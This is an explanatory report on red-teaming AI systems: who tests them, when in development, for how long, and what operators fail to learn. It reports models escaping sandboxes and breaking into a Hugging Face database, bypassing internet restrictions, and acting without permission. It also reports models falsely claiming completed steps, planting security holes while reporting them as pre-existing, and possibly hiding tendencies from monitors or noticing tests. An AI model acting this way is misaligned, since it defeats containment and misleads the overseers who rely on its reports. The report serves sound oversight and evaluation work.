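# When AI systems are red-teamed, by whom, and what their operators turn out not to know

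## What a red-teaming exercise is and who the operator is

Red-teaming is a structured attempt, by people or programs, to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the weaknesses it reveals. Testers may try to get a chatbot to give instructions for a weapon, or talk to it for hours as a lonely teenager might to see how it responds. Companies, universities and governments all do it.

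NIST, the US standards agency, defines AI red-teaming in its *artificial intelligence red-teaming* glossary entry as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often with the developer's cooperation. A fuller definition in the *glossary of terms* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, counts harmful or discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks from misuse as flaws. It repeats, almost word for word, the definition in a 2023 presidential order that is no longer in force. The industry's definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), also covers the data and infrastructure around a model. None of these texts specifies who should test, for how long, or what has to happen afterwards. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, asked whether a regulator could base a requirement on such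 loose definitions.

### Four ways to test one chatbot

Suppose a retailer puts a chatbot on its website that answers questions about orders and can issue small refunds.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The retailer might put 1,000 old customer questions to the bot, count the correct answers, then repeat the test on a rival product. An audit checks a system, and the organisation around it, against stated criteria. If the retailer has promised in writing to delete chat logs after 30 days, the auditor checks whether the logs are gone. In a penetration test, security specialists try to break into the computer system, say by getting from the chat window into the customer database.

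Red-team testers start by imagining a person who might use the system and what that person might do. One tester plays a fraudster who claims the parcel never came and keeps changing the story until the bot pays. Another plays an ordinary customer who mentions, halfway through a complaint about shoes, that she has taken too many pills. Nobody has written down the right answers beforehand, so part of the work is deciding what counts as a failure.

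Feffer and colleagues repeat a warning from older security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who mistake it for one may share less about their weak spots. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own work, also distinguishes red-teaming, which aims to imitate real attacks on a whole product, from safety benchmarks, which score only the model.

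In practice, red-teaming can overlap with benchmarking. A program that sends thousands of attack prompts to a model and reports an attack success rate (the share of attempts that a grader counts as successful) looks a lot like a benchmark, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) makes this complaint about automated red-teaming.

### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. These simulations were meant to make planners doubt their plans. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes the military red team as a group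 meant to challenge an institution's assumptions by thinking like its enemy. The Pentagon set up formal red-team units for this after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In computer security, the term took on a narrower meaning. The US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems in the 1980s, and "tiger teams" of specialists did similar work for other organisations in the 1990s. Microsoft founded an AI red team in 2018, well before language models were widely known. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

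Red-teaming changed in two ways when it moved from traditional security work to generative AI. First, its results became less repeatable. In traditional security work, the same input generally gives the same result. With generative models it may not, as Microsoft told security professionals in 2023, and a prompt that fails at first may work on a later attempt.

If a prompt draws a harmful reply with probability p, and attempts are independent, then n attempts produce at least one such reply with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, a tester has a bit less than a 10% chance of seeing a harmful reply in ten attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred. A tester who saw none in ten attempts has therefore learned rather little, and a service that receives the same prompt 10,000 times a day will give a harmful reply about a hundred times daily.

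What counts as harm has also changed. Security teams traditionally worry about stolen data, corrupted systems and services that go down, and mostly about damage to the organisation that owns them. A chatbot can cause harm without anyone breaking in, for example by repeating a racial stereotype or encouraging somebody's eating disorder. There may be no attacker at all. Microsoft had its testers look at how its Bing chatbot behaved with regular users as well as malicious ones.

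AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where programmers can often close a hole with a small change to the code. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Their example is the adversarial image, a picture with small alterations that make a classifier misread it, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. Sinha and colleagues concede that computer security also has flaws that can't be fixed, such as Spectre in processors, where the industry blocks the specific attacks it knows and adds further layers of defence.

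Sinha and colleagues conclude that AI red-teaming should be a branch of cyber red-teaming, the older practice. Their opponents think AI differs enough that the old structure would stifle a young field. The two communities work separately. In a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, no cyber paper described an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported a pre-engagement stage, in which testers and the system's owner agree on scope and rules. Papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do in practice, but the separation matters because a chatbot is a model inside a lot of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weaker.

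### How much early exercises differed

Organisations had no agreed method, so they devised their own. Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises that had some public record: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. They also categorised 104 research papers.

The exercises had different purposes. Anthropic looked for specific national security risks in one of its two, while other organisers asked for "harmful" behaviour without being more specific. The target could be a raw model, a model with protections in place, or a finished product. Depending on the exercise, the attackers were chosen experts, crowd workers, conference visitors or language models. The testing window, the time between a tester's first access to a system and the end of testing, also varied. Two of the reports mention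 six to seven months of red-teaming before release, whereas crowd workers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Testers in a hurry chose attacks that succeeded easily, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because those attacks worked.

Of the 104 papers, 69 cover harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and only 19 cover harms that everybody would recognise, such as leaked private data. The researchers who surveyed the papers think this effort is misplaced. Their classification is debatable, though, because they count bomb-making instructions as a disputed harm.

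All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The organisers proposed or made fixes, often without giving specifics, so an outsider could seldom tell whether a problem had been solved. In only three of the six did the organisers publish examples of what they had found. Feffer and colleagues wrote that it "verges on security theater" to offer red-teaming as the answer to every safety worry.

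The six cases behind that verdict were picked because they had reached the news or a public report, so they cannot represent the whole industry. A company that shelved a model after testing would be unlikely to have announced it. A release after testing may also mean that the repairs worked. The same survey also offers evidence in favour of red-teaming, since in every case the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

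Practice has not converged since. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated, and found that the instructions to testers varied along thirteen dimensions. One team just asked people to make the AI behave badly, while another named a single area of risk and listed its subcategories. Two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same kind of harm may share almost no instructions, so readers learn very little from the statement alone that a company "red-teamed" its model.

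### The life of a system and the people around it

During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, the developer feeds a language model enormous quantities of text. This produces a base model with broad knowledge and few limits on what it will produce. Engineers save copies, called checkpoints, during the run. A checkpoint may differ from the version customers eventually get, so the results of testing an early one may not apply to the released model.

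The developer then gives the model safety training, rewarding wanted answers and penalising unwanted ones, so that the model learns, among other things, to refuse dangerous requests. After that, engineers build the model into a system with a chat window, perhaps access to the web, and filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Filters and refusal training are both safeguards, meaning measures against harmful use or behaviour.

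Often the company's own staff use the system before anybody outside can. Release then opens it to customers or the public. Operation follows and lasts as long as somebody runs the system, watches it, updates it and deals with complaints. These steps overlap, and a model can go back for more training after release. Majumdar and colleagues define the life cycle more broadly, from when someone first asks whether the problem needs AI at all to when the system retires, and they want red teams to ask awkward questions at every stage.

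The developer is the organisation that trains the model. The operator is the organisation that runs the AI system, including the employees who supervise it and respond when it fails. These can be separate firms. When Microsoft built Bing Chat on GPT-4, OpenAI was the developer and Microsoft was the operator. A developer is also an operator if its engineers use its own unreleased model at work. In the chatbot example, the operator is the retailer, including whoever watches the support desk on a Sunday, and the user is the shopper.

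The red team attacks a system that the blue team builds, defends and repairs. An external evaluator is a tester who does not work for the developer, such as a research group, a contractor or a government institute.

Roles are less clearly defined in practice. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work close to it, and in several of their organisations the same person or unit acted as both red team and blue team. One interviewee researched new threats, simulated attacks, and then wrote up suggested fixes for other departments. The interviewees also disagreed about what the job was. Contractors talked about acting as hackers, while employees of technology companies talked more about judging how systems and users respond. A member of one social media company's team worked through a list of keywords and said the discussions never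 went beyond it. The sample is small, and more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, but the confusion fits what the surveys found in written sources.

### Gaps that a test reveals and gaps that it leaves

An operator knowledge gap is something an operator does not know about how a system fails, whom it harms, or how to respond, but needs to know to run it safely. For example, the retailer's support staff may not know that the bot invents a returns policy when customers write in Polish, or they may know about the problem but not know how to switch off refunds at the weekend.

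A test can reveal such a gap. Microsoft first had more than 20 specialists probe the raw GPT-4 model, without Microsoft's own safeguards. Later, more than 50 tested Bing Chat itself, with safeguards, in weekly rounds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they already had a list of risks from the raw model but still found others that Microsoft had not known about, and they changed their priorities to investigate them. The account is Microsoft's own and does not name the new risks, so we can't tell how serious they were.

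A badly timed test can fail to fill a gap in what the operator knows. Suppose the retailer's red team arrives a week before launch. This is a late add-on test, meaning red-teaming that first happens after the system is built, when its design is hard to change. The week may run out before anyone tries Polish. Or a tester may find the problem but report it to a project team that breaks up after the launch, so the support desk never sees the report. Either way, the retailer can truthfully say that it tested the bot, but the people running it know no more than before.

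Ren and colleagues report that red-teaming often takes place once a product exists and just before its release, which makes the findings hard to use in the design or in evaluation after launch. This gives some reason to think that the staff who run those products are uninformed, but that is an inference, because the study did not measure what they know. Majumdar and colleagues add that incident procedures written for ordinary IT may not suit AI failures, and that knowledge of how to recognise and handle a failure can be lost when a system is retired. Both points are plausible, but they rest on a conceptual argument without data.

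A long list of flaws from a pre-release test therefore shows that operators were ignorant before the test and that testing helped, but it cannot show that late testing keeps them ignorant. Blaming the timing would require a comparison between what operators know after a late test and what they know after an earlier one, or at least a failure in service that an earlier test would probably have caught. A flaw that survives testing is also not always a knowledge gap. The support desk may know all about the Polish customers and have a procedure for them, while the bot keeps inventing returns policies because nobody has found a way to stop it.

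## When in the development cycle the tests are run

The later a system is tested, the closer it is to the version customers will use, but the less of it the developer can still change. A model halfway through training is easy to change, but it will also keep changing as training continues, so a failure that testers find in March may be gone by June, and a new one may have appeared. A week before launch, testers can attack the real product with its filters and chat window in place, but retraining the model would mean missing the launch. By then, engineers can easily change only the filters and the written instructions that the model receives with each customer's message.

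METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies commonly set out when tests must happen, for example during training, before deployment and after it.

### Design

Before a model exists, a red team can only examine the plan for it. Majumdar and colleagues suggest asking the people behind a project what the system must never do. The red team then reviews the proposed architecture for places where someone could corrupt the data or where users might come to rely too much on the system. It should also check that the design includes monitoring and controls from the start, so that engineers don't have to retrofit them.

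For the retailer's chatbot, a sceptic might ask why the bot can pay refunds without a human involved, and who can switch refunds off on a Sunday. Changing the plan at this point takes a meeting, but after launch it might mean rebuilding the link between the bot and the payment system. Because the bot hasn't been built yet, nobody can test it and find, for example, that it invents a returns policy in Polish.

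*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that companies building the largest models do risk work before the final training run, the long and expensive one that produces the model, to keep the burden of that work down. This is plausible, but the recommendation does not rest on a measured saving.

### Checkpoints during training

Once training is under way, testers can try out checkpoints, which are most useful for finding out what a model knows and can do. Testers often use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get out of the model after defeating its safeguards.

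Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes tests on checkpoints of the model, which Anthropic later withheld from general sale, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic ran automated tests of chemical and biological weapons knowledge on several checkpoints and reported the highest score any of them reached. Red-teaming by human experts takes longer, so the experts had to start on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic then compared automated scores and concluded that this checkpoint had about the same risk-relevant capabilities as the model it released.

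That comparison works if the automated scores change whenever the abilities that worry the experts change. Anthropic also reports that the model saturates many of its most concrete tests, meaning it scores close to the maximum. Two versions with scores that high can still differ in ways the test is too easy to detect.

While a model is still being trained, the developer can repair almost any problem by changing the training data or the rewards, or by stopping the run. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview at several points after earlier versions had misbehaved. Testing a checkpoint can't show the effect of later training or of filters the developer hasn't added yet. The checkpoint may answer a question that the finished model refuses, or behave well but develop bad behavior later.

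### After safety training

After safety training, testers can find out whether the model's refusals hold. In its account for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it trains the model towards human preferences, red-teams the result, and then adds product-level measures such as monitoring. This order makes sense because engineers learn from successful attacks what the later measures need to catch. Testers still can't see how the model behaves inside the finished product. If they find something serious, the developer can run another round of safety training on the same base model, which is a much smaller job than starting again.

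Red-teaming of two older OpenAI models took place in several stages. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, quotes the schedules from the models' system cards, in a list that an AI model compiled and a person spot-checked. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 to test GPT-4, which launched about seven months later, in March 2023. We can't tell from the recruitment date how long any one expert had access to the model.

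From early March to late June 2024, GPT-4o testers had access to a series of snapshots at different stages of training and safeguard maturity. OpenAI launched the model on May 13, so roughly ten weeks of the testing came before the launch and six weeks after it.

A series of snapshots lets testers check whether a repair has worked and whether a new version has brought back an old fault. But the findings then apply to several different models, so an operator who reads about a failure from March needs to know whether it was still there in May. If a fault was in the launch version but testers first noticed it in late June, the public had been exposed to it for about six weeks.

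OpenAI still gives outside testers unfinished versions of its models. According to the GPT-5.5 system card, the biosecurity group SecureBio assessed two pre-release checkpoints in April 2026.

A late test can also lead to a deep repair, if the company is willing to give up a launch. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in the autumn of 2026 after internal testing showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it would push ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, and to build later models from it. None of the six early exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined had ended with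 a withheld model. OpenAI's decision was probably easier because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and a company that releases models this often loses little by skipping one.

### Before staff use

A developer's engineers often run a new model as an agent that carries out long tasks by itself, writes and runs code, and can reach some of the company's systems. Anthropic used to allow this as soon as a checkpoint had done well enough in tests run during training. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than earlier models, the company added a 24-hour testing window before engineers could use it this way.

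During those 24 hours, only a small group could use the model. A team drawn from several departments ran about a dozen checks in parallel. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal cryptographic keys or its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and it refused. The team also replayed a week of real coding requests from staff on the new model. The team found some warning signs, such as the model inventing steps that it claimed to have completed, but no evidence that it was consistently pursuing unwanted goals. Staff got access on February 24, 2026.

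Anthropic then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions of the model. The 24-hour test, run about six weeks before the model went to outside partners, had missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic, the operator in this case, admits that it still did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first gave them to its staff.

According to Anthropic's own review, the short window encouraged testers to concentrate on the most blatant failures. But the worst behaviour appeared in very long sessions, which are hard for the automated testing program to imitate. And because only a few people had access to the model, it was used for fewer kinds of task than it would be in normal use. Even a week with the same tools and the same small group might have missed much of the worst behaviour.

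The behaviour was also rare. Earlier versions, when asked to look for security holes in software, occasionally inserted holes and presented them as if they had already been there. Monitoring found clearly dishonest behaviour of this sort in fewer than two in a million of the model's outputs. At that rate, a tester would need to draw about 1.5 million outputs at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Testers can find the behaviour in far fewer attempts by trying to provoke it, but only if they think to look for it.

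Because all this happened before release, Anthropic could still change the training. It reports that the final version is greatly improved but not entirely free of the problem. It plans to repeat the 24-hour test for future models, first doing dry runs on an earlier checkpoint and then including more tests inside the tools that staff use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Limited staff use exposed behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. In one case the model had instructions to post its results only on the company's internal chat. After about an hour it found a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment meant to contain it, and published the results on a public website.

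OpenAI withdrew the model from staff and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring access, it replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. A replay is an imperfect test since, as OpenAI points out in a footnote, the model may behave differently the second time, partly by chance and partly because engineers can't rebuild the original situation exactly.

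### Why release is a poor trigger

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before public release is not enough for powerful AI models, because they can harm the public while they are still inside the company. Testing before sale suits cars and toys because they mostly endanger the customer. Before an AI model is released, however, a thief can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, or it can act outside its instructions when staff use it as an agent. A test run after months of staff use comes too late to prevent harm during those months. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

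It also points out that a company can take a model offline if it misbehaves in public, or stop staff from using it if it misbehaves internally, but stopping a training run doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

An example came eighteen months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One was an unreleased model, and the others were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares such events to an aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. The incident is also a problem for METR's minimum rule, because the damage happened during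 a test. A developer has to know that its test environment is secure before it puts a dangerous model inside.

For other risks, testing before release still makes sense. METR agrees that it prevents many harms, such as criminals using a public model for cyberattacks, but wants the earlier tests as well. The retailer's bot can do little damage before customers talk to it, so a test before launch covers most of the risk if there is time to act on the results.

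A rule can also tie safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. That requirement only works if someone measures the model's abilities during development. OpenAI did so with Astra, concluded on August 7, 2026 that it might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and began requiring monitoring whenever the model used tools.

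### OpenAI's pauses and its stage-by-stage reviews

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026), engineers used the time to strengthen and red-team the research environments and to extend monitoring. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

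A second pause followed in September, after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on the 20th and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes the company as saying it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and red-teaming the system further. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, in the Russian outlet The Insider, reports that other training restarted on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet.

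OpenAI had a safety case for the September run, meaning a written argument, with evidence, that the work was safe enough to go ahead. It relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first was wrong, but the second seems to have held, since OpenAI credits its monitor with detecting the incident. The incident came about a month after the company had reported red-teaming its research environments. The gap may have opened after that testing, but either way one round of testing had not settled whether the containment worked.

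OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, sets out the rules that resulted from these events. A model now passes through three stages. In the research stage, it stays in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. OpenAI evaluates the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review before it moves to the next.

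During training, OpenAI is less sure how the model will behave, so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding system. The company also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that any research job in which a model works as an agent must have an approved safety case.

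This gives staff use its own approval step, as METR had asked. OpenAI still decides whether the evidence is good enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

### Before and after release

Just before release, testers can attack the system that customers will use. Unless otherwise stated, the results in Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview come from the final snapshot with its safeguards on. At this stage, testers can find faults in how the parts work together, such as a filter that checks what a user types but not the document the user uploads. They can't reproduce the variety of public users. Anthropic's small pilot with outside partners, for example, produced no reports of serious incidents, although the company's own staff had encountered dozens with the early versions.

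At this point engineers can tighten a filter or rewrite the instructions in an afternoon, and they can also restrict who gets the system. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive security work, and warned them not to use it where a reckless action could do damage that is hard to reverse. Retraining is still possible, as the cancelled Astra release shows, but it is hard to ask for once a launch date has been announced.

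After release, users' varied inputs begin to expose rare faults that the testers missed. The operator can change the filters, go back to an older version or take the system offline, but some people will already have encountered the faults.

A monitor on a live system detects only what users happen to do, and only if its designers have set it up to detect that. A red team can also try things that no user has done yet. The two work best together, because each incident suggests new attacks, and the red team can test whether a repair also stops variations on the original. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. Anthropic runs a bug bounty for its filters against weapons-related requests, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses.

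Continued testing also matters because the system changes after launch. The retailer might connect its bot to a new payment service, or the supplier might replace the underlying model. Either change can make earlier test results out of date.

### What it costs to test more often

Testing checkpoints gives a developer early warning while training is still easy to change, but much of the work goes into versions that nobody will use. Experts may spend weeks on a checkpoint and then have to repeat part of the work on its successor, or else trust a comparison of automated scores, as Anthropic did. Giving outsiders early access also adds to the risk of theft, because more people handle an unreleased model.

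OpenAI estimates that continuous monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between jobs. It also says that stricter security rules for its research have caused great cost and delay. These are the company's own estimates, but it was competing with Anthropic and Google and had little reason to exaggerate how much its new precautions were slowing it down.

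It is harder to say whether the extra testing finds enough to justify this, because nobody has tested the same model on two schedules and compared the results. A pilot in March 2026 provides some evidence. A METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) draw on this pilot to argue that independent evaluators should work inside AI companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They argue that models and internal systems change so quickly that evaluators need to be there to follow the changes and check that repairs keep working. They accept that this takes up staff time, may slow other work, and exposes trade secrets.

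OpenAI has started with a more limited arrangement, signing agreements with four outside groups in November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will study models during training runs, while METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A third group, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

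Most operators have fewer choices. A retailer that rents its model from a developer normally never sees a checkpoint and can't change the training, whatever its tests find. But it can question the design before anyone builds the bot, test the finished product while there is still time to delay the launch, and run the same attacks again whenever the supplier changes the model.

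## How much time testers get and what the rules require

In the cases where the length has been disclosed, AI companies have usually given outside testers between three working days and three weeks to test a new model before its release. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers suggests at least 20 working days for most tests of serious risks. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the binding law behind the code, doesn't specify a number of days.

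### Testing windows on the public record

The testing windows below come from system cards and testers' reports that miclchen quotes. The last column gives the approximate number of weekdays in each window. Two of the testers, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), are government bodies.

| Model and release | Tester | Disclosed window | Working days |
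|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | about 5 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 12 days | about 8 |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | about 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | most of the work in one week | about 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 10 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks | about 15 |
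| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | about 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | one week | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | one week | about 5 |
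| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | about 6 |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The two for o3 would agree if OpenAI counted only working days, but that is a guess. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the outside testers' time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as one week in one passage and less than a week in another. miclchen's list, which an AI model compiled, attributes the shorter figure to a different paper.

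Testers who get access a week before launch also don't necessarily spend the whole week testing. US CAISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for a week and red-teamed it for at least two or three days, so other work may have taken up about half the week. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. OpenAI released the model on August 7, and it is unclear whether METR could still use it in the last few days before release.

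The list covers only models for which somebody published a duration. Outsiders tested many others for an unknown length of time. Google appears in miclchen's list only with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, which outsiders tested for "a number of weeks". Seven of the thirteen rows above describe METR's testing. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but it gives no durations, so it doesn't show whether testing windows have grown since the spring.

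In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced testing time. According to The Decoder's summary of the article, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers had only days to evaluate o3. People involved in the work described it as less thorough and short of resources, and sources attributed the rush to competition with Meta, Google and xAI. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, in which engineers train a model further on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become, only on older, weaker models. A former technical employee criticised the company for testing checkpoints still in development.

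OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the extra training, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did.

The newspaper's "just days" is hard to reconcile with METR's two or three weeks on o3, unless its sources were talking about other testers who had less time. The six months for GPT-4 probably describe the whole campaign rather than any one expert's access. OpenAI's point about automation is fair for existing tests, which a program can run overnight, but weaker for experiments that nobody has designed yet.

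### What fits into a week

Suppose a biosecurity group gets access to a new model on a Monday, and the developer wants results by the following Monday. The group spends the first day connecting its test software to the model. To test the model as an agent, it also needs a scaffold, the program that gives the model tools and feeds the result of each step back to it. On Tuesday the group runs what it already has, perhaps public benchmarks, its own unpublished questions and a few prompts that got past earlier models' refusals.

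On Wednesday somebody reads the transcripts and notices that the model failed a third of the tasks because the scaffold cut its answers short. The low score makes the model look less dangerous than it is. The group fixes the fault and reruns the tests on Thursday, then writes its report on Friday, having barely read the second set of transcripts.

If one round of running tests, reading transcripts and fixing faults takes three working days, a five-day window allows one full round and part of a second, while a 20-day window allows six full rounds.

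Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues describe similar limits, based on public evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts. They write that in one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses, using basic prompts, simple red-teaming and public benchmarks. Testers usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones, build a suitable scaffold or rerun tests that failed. A longer window allows all of this and lets them repeat each test often enough to separate a real result from luck, which matters a lot when a failure is rare. They can also recheck alarming results, so a longer window should reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. This is plausible expert judgement, but the paper doesn't measure how many more faults testers find with more time.

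Developing a new test takes the longest. Testers have to decide what behaviour would count as evidence and write tasks that might provoke it. They then need specialists to check the answers and must try the test on older models to see whether it distinguishes weak models from strong ones. They can do much of this without the new model, so a group that tests every major release can keep its tools ready and get more done in a week than a newcomer would. But it can't prepare for behaviour it first sees after testing begins.

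Apollo Research, which looks for deception and similar behaviour in AI models, decided in early 2026 not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave Apollo one checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and another on the Monday, then launched the model on Thursday, February 5. That left eight working days at most, and, according to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less. According to the system card, Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time.

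Apollo's earlier work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests why such experiments can't be rushed. That model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo said it might have recognised them as tests. A model that behaves well because it notices the test will get the same score as an honest one, so testers need further experiments to tell them apart. Because Apollo declined, anyone planning to run Opus 4.6 had to decide without Apollo's opinion. A quick report based on the usual tests might have been worse, because readers could have taken a good score as reassurance.

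A developer could allow more testers instead of more days. Twenty people working for two days provide as much labour as two people working for twenty, and they can try more kinds of attack at once. But they still can't rerun a test until somebody has found out what was wrong with it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues assume that the number of testers stays the same however long the testing window is, so they don't address this trade-off.

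AI agents can take over some of the reading. In the summer of 2026, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days inside OpenAI investigating how the company's models had broken into Hugging Face. They had so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, according to Charnock and colleagues' paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies.

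Some questions can't be answered just by giving testers more time with the model. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to hide those tendencies from the developer's monitoring. METR argues that testers can't check this with an ordinary pre-release test because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

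### What a longer window costs

For the developer, the main drawback of a longer window is delay. Its staff also have to supervise the outside testers, answer their questions and keep a working version of the model available, when the same staff may be needed for the launch. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest appointing one employee to handle contact with the testers, and using standard terms so that the two sides don't negotiate every evaluation from scratch.

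Starting tests before the model is finished avoids the delay, but the model may change a lot in 20 working days. OpenAI gave METR an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for a week, whereas METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers need 20 working days with the final version, its release has to wait four weeks. At the pace OpenAI planned for its Astra models, one testing period would take up the whole interval between two of them.

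A developer that can't give testers enough time can partly compensate by giving them more information or deeper access to the model. For example, testers who can see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word can repeat a test fewer times and still get a reliable result. This has limits because testers also need time to use what they receive, and someone with three days can make little use of a large file of internal results.

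### The EU's 20 working days

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose misuse or failure could cause large-scale damage. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, carry out and document adversarial testing (which includes red-teaming), and assess and reduce the risks.

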